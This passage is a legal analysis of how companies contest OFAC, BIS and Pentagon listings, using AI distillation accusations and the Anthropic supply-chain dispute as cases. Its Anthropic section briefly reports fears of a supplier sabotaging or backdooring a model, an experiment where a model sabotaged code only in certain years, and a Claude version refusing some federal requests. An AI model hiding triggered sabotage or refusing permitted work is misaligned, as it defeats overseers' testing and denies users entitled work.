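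The narrower charge would probably satisfy the "reasonable cause to believe" test for the Entity List if BIS saw the underlying records and treated distillation as conduct that justifies a listing. The Treasury would still have to connect the Opus campaign to a significant threat before it could use the cyber order. An official who wanted to act against Moonshot would have done better to start with the Opus campaign than with Fable.

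### Since September

The Next Web thought that governments make such accusations in advisories like September's shortly before they discuss sanctions. No sanctions on Moonshot followed that autumn, and BIS did not include it among the companies it listed with Megaspeed on 23 November. No public listing of Moonshot has emerged since, nor has a published test of K3 for Fable's answers or an American watermark.

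The absence of a listing is weak evidence about the strength of the government's case, because a government with excellent evidence might also have waited for diplomatic reasons. DeepSeek's listing had already stalled for such reasons in June, and in November President Trump was travelling to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, as Tang reported.

The agencies' advice may produce better evidence in future cases. They suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If the changes were distinctive enough, a company could later look for them in a rival's model, as it would for a watermark. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and never find out.

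## How can a company challenge an OFAC or BIS listing?

If an American agency listed Moonshot, the company's chances of getting off the list would depend largely on which agency it was. A company can challenge OFAC's decisions in federal court, although judges usually defer to the agency. Congress has barred most court challenges to BIS's decisions, so a company on the Entity List mainly has to persuade the officials who listed it to remove it.

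### Asking OFAC to reconsider

If OFAC blocked Moonshot's property under the cyber order, on the ground that the company knowingly used stolen business information, it would not have to warn Moonshot first. The freeze would stay in place while Moonshot objected.

Moonshot would probably start by asking for the evidence. OFAC gives listed parties a "courtesy document" on request. Global Sanctions' practical guide, *US De-listing*, describes this as a redacted summary of the evidence, but OFAC's request form defines it as a list of sources containing unclassified information that supports the listing. Moonshot might learn from such a list that OFAC had relied on Anthropic's September report and some newspaper articles, but not necessarily which accounts OFAC thought were Moonshot's. The company would need to know that to argue that the accounts belonged to a reseller. Moonshot could also request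 the full file under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the Treasury can withhold classified and law-enforcement material there too.

The next step is a petition for removal. Section 501.807 of eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* lets a company argue that OFAC never had a sufficient basis for the listing, for example because it confused two companies. A company can also argue that the circumstances behind the listing no longer apply. OFAC (2026) opened an online portal for petitions on 29 June, so that it could collect more information at the start and send fewer questionnaires. The portal did not change the legal standard, as Troutman's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) points out. A petition now goes through these steps:

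1. OFAC aims to check within 7 to 10 business days that the petition is complete.
2. It reinvestigates the case and may consult other agencies. If it has questions, it typically sends the first set within 90 days.
3. It may meet the company, but it can refuse.
4. It grants or denies the petition in writing. The regulation sets no deadline for this.

The petition has to answer every ground for the listing. If OFAC had listed Moonshot both for stealing information and for using it, disproving the theft would not be enough. A company can petition again after a denial, but unless it offers new arguments or evidence, OFAC may reject the new petition by pointing to its earlier decision.

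An AI developer would find it hard to show that OFAC lacked a sufficient basis for listing it. To prove that it had not trained K3 on Claude's answers, Moonshot would have to open its training data to the Treasury. That data is among its most valuable secrets, and American officials have publicly sided with its rivals. China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

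Arguing that circumstances have changed is easier in some ways. Moonshot could stop using proxy services, dismiss the managers responsible and let an auditor inspect its accounts. But this would come close to admitting wrongdoing, and K3 would keep what it had already learned. The regulation's examples of remedies, such as reorganising the company or replacing its officers, work best when the problem is who controls the company. OFAC listed the Russian aluminium company Rusal and its parent EN+ in April 2018 because the billionaire Oleg Deripaska controlled them. It removed both in January 2019, after he had cut his stake and given up control. If OFAC listed Moonshot for its own conduct, removing a controlling owner would not resolve the problem.

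### Suing OFAC

A company can sue without petitioning the agency first, because a listing counts as a final decision. Companies usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on challenging federal agencies. A judge can set a listing aside if it is arbitrary, breaks the law or lacks substantial evidence in the administrative record.

A large advantage of petitioning OFAC before suing is that the company can add its own expert evidence to the record. The judge normally reads only what OFAC had before it when it decided. If Moonshot commissioned a test of K3 and put the results in a petition, they would become part of the record for OFAC's decision on that petition. The judge would probably refuse to consider them if Moonshot first produced them in court.

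OFAC's evidence does not have to meet trial standards. The leading case concerns the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that OFAC listed in December 2001 for funding Hamas. The charity objected that much of the evidence was hearsay, meaning second-hand statements from people who had not testified. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit held that OFAC could rely on a broad range of material, including intelligence and hearsay. When prosecutors later took the charity to trial, the first jury could not agree on a verdict. A second jury convicted it and five of its leaders in 2008, seven years after OFAC froze its money.

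Later cases extended the same approach to press reports. Fernando Zevallos, the Peruvian airline founder, lost in 2015 partly because the burden in a removal petition falls on the petitioner. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether OFAC had acted reasonably in refusing to remove him from the list, not whether he was still a drug trafficker. Deripaska argued that OFAC had relied on newspaper articles and other second-hand claims. He lost in the district court in 2021 and in the D.C. Circuit in 2022, almost four years after OFAC listed him. OFAC also had better evidence, including his own remark that he did not separate himself from the Russian state.

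Companies and individuals who sue have rarely won by objecting to secret evidence. Gafur Rakhimov, an Uzbek businessman who led the international boxing association, complained that OFAC had withheld most of its reasons for linking him to organised crime. A district judge ruled against him in 2020, accepting unclassified summaries in place of evidence that OFAC would not release. That year another judge upheld OFAC's refusal to remove Fulmen, an Iranian engineering company, from a list of parties linked to weapons proliferation, although Fulmen had not seen all the evidence. EU judges had earlier annulled the EU's listing of Fulmen because the authorities had not substantiated it.

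These rulings would make a listing of Moonshot easy to defend. The record could include Anthropic's report, the September advisory, Kratsios's posts and news stories about all of them. A judge would see many sources that agreed, but several of them might come from a single source, as with the reports about DeepSeek and China Mobile. Courts let OFAC use press reports, but nothing requires OFAC to work out how many independent observations those reports are based on.

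The government can show classified evidence to the judge alone, and this evidence is even harder to check when it is technical. A judge can often tell whether officials have read an intercepted message about a bribe correctly, but it takes training to notice that one address in a list of servers is a Tor exit node or that a proxy service rents out another. In an ordinary lawsuit the opposing expert would check for this, but when the judge reads the file alone, the only experts who have seen it work for the government.

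### Constitutional claims

Two American charities have won rulings that OFAC violated the Constitution, with different practical results.

OFAC froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity, during an investigation in 2004 and listed it later that year. It relied on three reasons but for years told the charity about only one. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. The court said OFAC should also have considered ways to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence, such as providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with security clearance. It held that the freeze violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable seizures, because OFAC had not obtained a warrant. But the court found substantial evidence for the listing and concluded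 that better notice would not have changed the outcome, so the charity stayed on the list.

KindHearts, an Ohio charity, had more success in court. OFAC froze its assets in 2006 while investigating it, but never made a final listing. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio held that the freeze was a seizure that needed probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that a crime occurred. He also found that OFAC had not given KindHearts a proper explanation or a meaningful chance to respond. The charity later settled with the government, which lifted the freeze. KindHearts then gave its remaining money to other charities and shut down.

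A Chinese developer might not be able to claim due process, because a foreign organisation can do so only if it has substantial connections with the United States. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit allowed a due process claim by an Iranian opposition group that had an office in Washington and a claim to a small bank account there. A year later it rejected one from a group that had no property or presence in the country. Alibaba would probably qualify because it runs data centres in the United States, but a developer whose only American presence is a website might not.

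Owning property in the United States can give even a Chinese-owned company procedural rights. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence behind the order and respond to it before losing its property. The court did not review the President's judgement that the projects were a security risk.

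### Winning on the meaning of the law

OFAC's clearest recent defeat was over the legal meaning of "property", not over evidence. In August 2022 it listed Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from, saying that North Korea's Lazarus Group had used it to launder more than $455 million. Six users sued, and nobody disputed that criminals had used the service. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Part of Tornado Cash consisted of programs on a blockchain that nobody could change, delete or stop other people from using. The court held that nobody could own such programs, so they were not "property" that the emergency powers act allows OFAC to block.

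OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025 and argued that this ended the lawsuit over the listing. The trial judge disagreed, and the next month he declared the listing unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing it.

The *Van Loon* ruling drew on *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision that ended *Chevron* deference. Under *Chevron*, courts had for forty years generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) cites *Van Loon* as an example of how a court does this.

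An AI developer could make a similar argument about open weights, because Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies of K3 or stop anyone from running them. But Moonshot licenses its open models, which implies that it still claims some ownership, and it owns its bank accounts, computers and future models. The argument might protect Americans who already have a copy, but it would hardly help the company.

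*Loper Bright* would matter more in a dispute over distillation, but only under some laws. The trade-secret act is a statute, so a judge would decide independently whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. The President wrote the cyber order, whose key word is "misappropriated", and courts have traditionally given officials more freedom to interpret executive orders they administer. The Treasury could therefore avoid the harder legal question by using the cyber order. *Loper Bright* did not change how courts review findings of fact, so it would not help a company that admits distillation is unlawful but denies having done it.

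### Asking the End-User Review Committee

A company on the Entity List can challenge its listing mainly by sending the End-User Review Committee a written request that explains why the listing is wrong or no longer necessary. BIS created an explicit right to request removal in August 2008 (BIS, 2008). Moloney notes that lawyers also advise companies to cooperate with the government and set up an export compliance programme.

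The End-User Review Committee has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. Three of the four permanent members can therefore list a company over the fourth's objection, and one member can keep it listed even if new evidence convinces the other three that the listing was a mistake.

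Suppose new evidence gives each of four members an 80% chance of voting for removal, and they decide independently. The chance that all four vote for removal is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With the Treasury as a fifth voter, it falls to about 33%. Real members discuss cases and influence one another, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

The same committee also runs a list of trusted foreign buyers who can receive some goods without individual licences. The voting rules for that list are reversed, and BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to admit a buyer and a majority to remove one. For both lists, it takes fewer votes to restrict trade than to allow it, which is reasonable if wrongly letting goods through does more harm than wrongly stopping them. But it means a company can stay listed on evidence that would not have been enough to list it.

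An agency that loses a vote can take the matter to a more senior committee, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President, but the company cannot appeal within the government. BIS conducts its own review before the committee votes, and that review has no deadline. The regulation then gives the committee 30 days to vote after its chair circulates the proposal. Companies can therefore wait for years without anyone breaking the rule. According to Moloney, Vortex Electronics, FIMCO and Hosoda Taiwan each waited three years to get off the list, and Hefei Bitland, a Chinese computer maker, waited four.

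### Why courts seldom review the Entity List

A company that the committee turns down generally cannot seek the court review it could seek against OFAC. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts the government's work under the act from the APA's rules on judicial review, with narrow exceptions. This removes the usual right to have a judge decide whether an agency acted arbitrarily or without substantial evidence.

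In July 2020, BIS put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List, saying that it used forced labour. The United States accuses the Chinese authorities of subjecting Uyghurs in the region to forced labour. The mill denied the allegation and asked BIS for relief, then sued and asked for a temporary order lifting the restriction. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit explained that the only statutory claim still available was that the agency had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers.

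Such a claim must meet three conditions. Any bar on judicial review must be implied, not express, the company must have no other way to get the question reviewed, and the agency must have plainly violated a specific and mandatory prohibition. The court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in American football.

The mill argued that Congress had tied the list to weapons, terrorism, military programmes that pose a threat and attacks on infrastructure, and had mentioned human rights only in a separate clause. The court replied that another clause lets the Commerce Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. No clause prohibited listing companies over human rights, so the court found that BIS had not clearly broken the law.

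That reasoning would probably also allow BIS to list a company for distillation. The act's stated aims include keeping American leadership in science and technology, and no clause forbids listing companies that copy AI models. Moonshot could still argue to the committee, though not to a judge, that distillation is ordinary commercial behaviour.

The mill also argued that BIS had not supplied the "specific and articulable facts" that its own test requires. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulation could support an *ultra vires* claim, and in any case declined to examine the factual findings because doing so would bring back the review Congress had ruled out. BIS has to meet the test, but a listed company has no obvious way to get a court to check whether it did.

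Moloney expects *Loper Bright*, which ended *Chevron* deference, to bring closer scrutiny of agencies but thinks courts will probably still uphold BIS's broad reading of national security. In *Changji Esquel* (2022), the D.C. Circuit explained that *ultra vires* review was already more favourable to the government than *Chevron*, and that foreign affairs called for even more deference, so there is reason to doubt that *Loper Bright* will make much difference to BIS.

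In June 2025, the Supreme Court made *ultra vires* claims harder for companies to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a dispute about storing nuclear waste, it stressed how narrow these claims are and repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of them to a Hail Mary pass in football.

### Claims that remain against BIS

Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, reviews the other possible challenges and considers none likely to succeed. One is an APA suit over a particular enforcement action, but this would usually be open to a supplier that BIS had penalised, not to the listed company. Another is to argue that Congress gave away too much of its power when it passed the act, an argument American courts have very rarely accepted.

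Teter also thinks an *ultra vires* claim is possible against the widest restrictions on listed companies, those that cover foreign-made goods with no military use. Under the act, controls that the United States imposes alone "should be limited" to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. A court would probably read "should" as advice, but the D.C. Circuit requires a mandatory prohibition. Teter argues that Washington weakened its claim to be protecting national security by suspending the rule on listed companies' affiliates as part of a bargain with China. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but an agency's motives are largely irrelevant when a court asks only whether the agency had the power to act.

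A due-process claim against a BIS listing faces a different obstacle, because the listing restricts what a company can buy in future, whereas OFAC takes control of property the company already owns. The Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The mill in Xinjiang pleaded due process, but the D.C. Circuit did not rule on that claim because the mill's request for a temporary order rested on other grounds.

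The Freedom of Information Act has been more useful. BIS added YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, to the Entity List in December 2022 because it saw a risk that YMTC would pass American goods to two listed companies, Huawei and Hikvision. YMTC's lawyers at Husch Blackwell asked for the proposal behind the decision and sued in 2024 when they had not received it. BIS found 553 pages and eventually released about a quarter of them, most only in part.

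In October 2025 Judge John Bates rejected BIS's justification for withholding the rest of the pages, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). BIS had said that releasing top-secret material would cause grave damage but had not explained how. Bates also thought BIS had read the export act's secrecy clause too broadly, because the act calls for a transparent system. He did not order BIS to release the pages, and he declined for now to inspect them himself. The ruling gave BIS another chance to justify withholding them, almost three years after the listing.

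YMTC had filed a second suit the month before, alleging that the committee had relied on inaccurate information from YMTC's competitors, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025) reports. YMTC had also asked for removal, sent BIS sales records and technical information, and offered further safeguards against diversion. The allegation about competitors is unproven, and YMTC could not know what was in the file it was trying to get. But an AI developer that BIS listed based on a rival's account logs would be in the same position, strongly suspecting where the evidence came from but having no right to see it.

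A company's options in court depend on which list it is on. YMTC's other lawsuit, filed against the Pentagon in December 2025, challenges its place on the 1260H list. YMTC could challenge that listing itself because Congress has not exempted the 1260H list from the APA.

### How listings end

OFAC announces removals but does not routinely publish its denials, so outsiders cannot calculate how often petitions succeed. It expects about 300 submissions a year through the new portal, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury's OFAC Goes Digital*. Some of those may only ask for a courtesy document. BIS does not publish a success rate either. The reasons for individual removals are easier to find:

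| Removed party | Added | Removed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusal and EN+ | OFAC, April 2018 | January 2019 | Deripaska gave up control |
| Tornado Cash | OFAC, August 2022 | March 2025 | An appeals court ruled that the law did not cover its programs |
| 518 people and organisations under the Syria programme | OFAC, various dates | June 2025 | The President ended the programme |
| A Chinese police forensic institute | BIS, 2020 | November 2023 | China agreed to cooperate against fentanyl |
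| Hefei Bitland | BIS, July 2020 | 2024 | BIS cited information it had received and the committee's review |
| Sandvine, a Canadian network company | BIS, February 2024 | October 2024 | It left dozens of countries after complaints that governments used its products for censorship |

In most of these cases somebody's behaviour or policy changed. None of the published reasons amounts to an admission that the original facts were wrong, although the wording for Hefei Bitland is vague enough to cover one. BIS had listed Hefei Bitland in the same July 2020 notice as the Xinjiang mill, also over forced labour. The mill sued and was still on the list when it lost in 2022. The committee removed Hefei Bitland two years later.

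These selected examples do not show how common each reason is, but they suggest that a developer would do better to offer changes than to dispute evidence. Sandvine was removed from the list after eight months. An innocent developer has less to offer because it cannot promise to stop something it never did, though it could still agree to inspections.

### Technical evidence in court

No U.S. court appears to have tested a technical attribution in a reported ruling on an OFAC or BIS listing. The OFAC cases were about who controlled a business, whom somebody had paid or what sector a company worked in. *Diegelmann v. Yellen* (D.D.C. 2024), for example, concerned two German brothers whom OFAC had listed because it believed they operated in Russia's metals and mining sector. Contracts and company records are usually enough to settle that kind of question, but it is much harder to establish whether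 an account belongs to a developer or its reseller.

The Tornado Cash litigation came closest to testing technical evidence in court, but both sides accepted that North Korean hackers had used the service. Hackers and spy agencies seldom sue, and the Export Control Reform Act keeps courts from reviewing the facts behind Entity List decisions. An AI developer blocked by OFAC could be the first to put technical evidence before a judge.

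The judge would decide whether OFAC had considered the important evidence and given a sensible explanation, not whether the developer had copied anything. The developer's best chance would therefore be to show that OFAC had ignored a specific flaw in its evidence. Suppose OFAC relied on a distillation test that can identify the wrong teacher model when the true one is not among the candidates. If the developer had pointed this out in its petition and OFAC had denied the petition without addressing it, a judge could well find the denial arbitrary.

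If OFAC had replied that account records pointed the same way, the judge would probably accept the decision, even if a statistician would put the combined probability below one half. A developer that won might not get its money back immediately, because courts usually send the case back to the agency, which can list the company again with a better explanation.

A criminal trial would test the evidence far more thoroughly, because the defence could cross-examine the government's analysts and call its own experts. But someone from the company would first have to appear in an American court, which the programmer charged over the Sony hack has never done.

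## When have courts found the evidence for a restriction too thin?

Judges have examined the facts behind a restriction most closely in cases against the Pentagon, because Congress left the Pentagon's lists and supplier exclusions open to court review. Judges blocked two listings of Chinese companies in 2021 and upheld two others in 2025 under a newer law. In 2026 two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. These cases concern corporate ties and predicted behaviour, so no judge had to decide who was behind a hack or a distillation campaign.

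### Xiaomi and Luokung

On 14 January 2021, the Pentagon added the smartphone maker Xiaomi to a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Congress had ordered the list in the defence law for fiscal year 1999, but the Pentagon named no companies until 2020. An executive order that November forbade Americans to buy shares in companies on the list, so Xiaomi stood to lose its American investors.

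The 1999 law covered companies that China's military or a government ministry owned or controlled, and companies "affiliated with" either. The Pentagon relied on affiliation. According to the Cato Institute, the Pentagon noted in its decision memo that a Chinese ministry had honoured Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as an outstanding builder of Chinese socialism. It also noted that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI, which it had called essential to modern military operations in a report. It then concluded that Xiaomi met the criteria.

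Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the restrictions on 12 March. He found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained the listing, had gone beyond the 1999 law and lacked substantial evidence, as Debevoise's *Recent Developments in the CCMC Designations of Xiaomi Corporation* (2021) explains. He read "affiliated with" as requiring effective control or common ownership, but Xiaomi's founders held most of the company's votes.

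Both facts in the memo were true, but they were poor evidence of military ties. Hundreds of Chinese executives had received Lei's award, including one from an infant-formula company, and phone makers everywhere were investing in 5G and AI. An independent phone maker would be about as likely to fit the description as one with military ties, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Contreras also doubted that national security was at stake, since the Pentagon had not used its power for almost twenty years.

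In May the government agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, as *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* reports. Contreras had decided only that Xiaomi was likely to win on the record before him, and nobody established whether better evidence existed.

Contreras also suspended the restrictions on Luokung, a Beijing company that sells mapping and location software, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (2021). The Pentagon had relied mainly on Luokung's business with Chinese state bodies and on possible military uses of its technology. Contreras again required evidence that the Chinese state controlled the company, and selling to a government does not put a supplier under its control. Luokung dropped its lawsuit in June, after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S.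 Department of Defense* (2021).

### Hesai and DJI

Congress had already written a replacement, section 1260H, which makes a listing much easier to defend. It covers "military-civil fusion contributors", and the Pentagon does not have to show that anyone in the Chinese state controls them. A company qualifies through specified ties, such as knowingly receiving state help through science programmes that China's military planning bodies started. Since amendments in 2024, these ties have included a "Single Champion" title, which the Chinese government gives to leading manufacturers in specialised markets. Congress thus made one kind of state award a ground for listing, although that sort of evidence had failed against Xiaomi.

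In 2025, Judge Paul Friedman upheld the section 1260H listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones. ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist* reports that he rejected the Pentagon's claim that Chinese ministries directly controlled DJI. The Pentagon had also apparently confused two industrial zones with similar names. But he found that state subsidies connected DJI to China's security apparatus and that its drones had real military uses, even though the company's own rules forbid them.

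The Pentagon based its subsidy finding on a government designation and a news article. In December 2020 a Chinese planning agency with links to the military had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". The article reported that such centres received cash subsidies, tax breaks and money from state funds, and the Pentagon inferred that DJI was receiving them.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that inference on 14 August 2026 in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Judge Garcia noted that the article described the centres as enjoying the benefits, not merely as eligible for them, and that a company would normally use a tax break on imported equipment if it had one. The opinion also cited the article's account of DJI's long record of obtaining other subsidies. DJI's lawyers asserted that the company had never received any help through its status,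 but the court gave this no weight against the evidence in the record.

The Chinese agency had given 1,636 companies this status, so the status alone is weak evidence that a company works for the military. It would probably not have been enough under the 1999 law, just as Lei's award was not. But section 1260H required the Pentagon to show only that DJI received help from a particular part of the state, and the status was good evidence of that.

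DJI won on a different finding, that it "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation except the heading. Friedman had upheld the finding by drawing on other parts of the report and on the arguments of the government's lawyers. The appeals court held that he could not, because judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. It sent the question back to Friedman, who may now read the classified explanation and consider whether DJI's lawyers should see any of it.

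Hesai won on procedural grounds four days later. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia wrote that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. Due process applies when the government both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for certain federal contracts.

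DJI might have won the same way, but in its appeal it argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade. That claim was hard to support because DJI had about 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

The Pentagon had argued that advance notice would give companies time to hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court saw no particular reason to expect that of Hesai, which was publicly traded and already on the list. It also refused to assume that a reply from Hesai would have changed nothing. During the first lawsuit, the Pentagon had withdrawn its original listing and immediately issued a new one with more reasons and evidence, which Hesai had no chance to answer beforehand.

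The court did not review the evidence, and it left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure. Both companies are also on the June 2026 list, for new reasons. DJI's include a Single Champion title and an affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The court thought it unclear whether the new reasons had factual support or would be enough by themselves.

The test for evidence was formally the same for Xiaomi and DJI. The D.C. Circuit described the threshold for substantial evidence as "not high", and it gives agencies considerable freedom to draw inferences. The change in the law explains most of the difference in outcome. The Pentagon also documented its case against DJI better, in a report that cited a source for each step from the award to the subsidies.

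### Kaspersky: a risk without proven misconduct

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. In December Congress passed a law banning the software from federal systems.

The government's case rested on what antivirus software does and where Kaspersky was based. The software can read nearly every file on a computer and may send suspicious ones to the company's servers. Officials feared that the Russian government could exploit that access, with or without the company's consent, because Russian law can require companies to assist its intelligence services. That October, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret American files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping the hackers.

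Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in November 2018 in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security*. It held that the ban protected federal computers and was not a punishment, so Congress did not have to find that Kaspersky had done anything wrong, and the court did not have to decide whether the newspaper reports were true.

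Kaspersky also challenged the department's earlier order, but the court held that overturning it would not help the company, because the new law would keep its software out anyway. No judge therefore reviewed whether the department's file contained substantial evidence. Kaspersky put the total value of its federal licences at less than $54,000, so its direct loss was small.

The same reasoning would support keeping DeepSeek's chatbot off federal computers even without proof that any data had reached Chinese officials. It would be much weaker support for freezing the company's assets, which goes well beyond protecting federal computers.

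### Anthropic: a contract dispute

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 arose from a disagreement over contract terms. In court, the parties disputed whether Anthropic might in future tamper with its own product. The government did not accuse the company of hacking, copying or smuggling anything, and the case involved no forensic attribution.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War), ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law was inadequate for AI surveillance.

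On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

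The formal determinations followed on 3 March, under the two supply-chain statutes that apply to the military (10 U.S.C. 3252) and to federal agencies generally (41 U.S.C. 4713). Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and it sued in both on 9 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo:

| The Pentagon's reason | Anthropic's answer, or what the record showed |
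|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | It cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and an installed model does not change by itself |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | It had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits when the Pentagon called |
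| An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation | The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use |
| Anthropic had become hostile in the press | It had a constitutional right to speak publicly about AI safety |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her order, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), describes the Pentagon's record as "slim". By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could reach installed models. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

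Lin held that this did not meet the military statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read the definition as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.

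She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted stricter limits for two years while granting the company a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin added, citing the Hesai ruling, that Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon was free to use another supplier.

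The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it had refused to suspend that exclusion, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

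The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The military statute requires an "adversary", while the general one covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design. A domestic supplier that builds its own policy into a model fits the general statute's wording much more easily. The judges also differed over how far to trust the Pentagon's prediction. Lin wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job.

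The Pentagon had a reasonable technical worry. Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the federal disease-control agency, though the company helped fix the problem. Anthropic's own experiment with a model that sabotaged code only in certain years had also shown that testing might miss a hidden behaviour. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

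However, a public refusal is weak evidence that a company plans secret sabotage, since a saboteur would do better to sign the contract and say nothing. The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic might openly train future models to decline certain work, and the Pentagon could respond to that by buying from another company. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the hearing in May. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That is a fair reason for a wider exclusion, but Michael's memo did not mention it.

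The government has narrowed what it says the military designation covers. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even to write software for a national security system under a general licence, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business between contractors and Anthropic.

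At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the general statute. On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Lin's ruling against the military designation also stood, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### What separated the records that survived

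When the government lost these cases, its facts were usually true, but the judges found that they did not support the legal conclusion. Lei had received his award, Luokung had done business with the state, and Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon in public. DJI's technology-centre status was no more sinister than Lei's award, but it came with money, and the newer law covers companies that receive state help.

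Courts also require an agency to record its own reasons before it acts and to explain them well enough for a judge to follow. The Pentagon could not defend its redacted finding on DJI with arguments its lawyers made later. Much of its case against Anthropic in California had the same weakness, because Hegseth announced the designation three days before Michael finished the memo meant to justify it.

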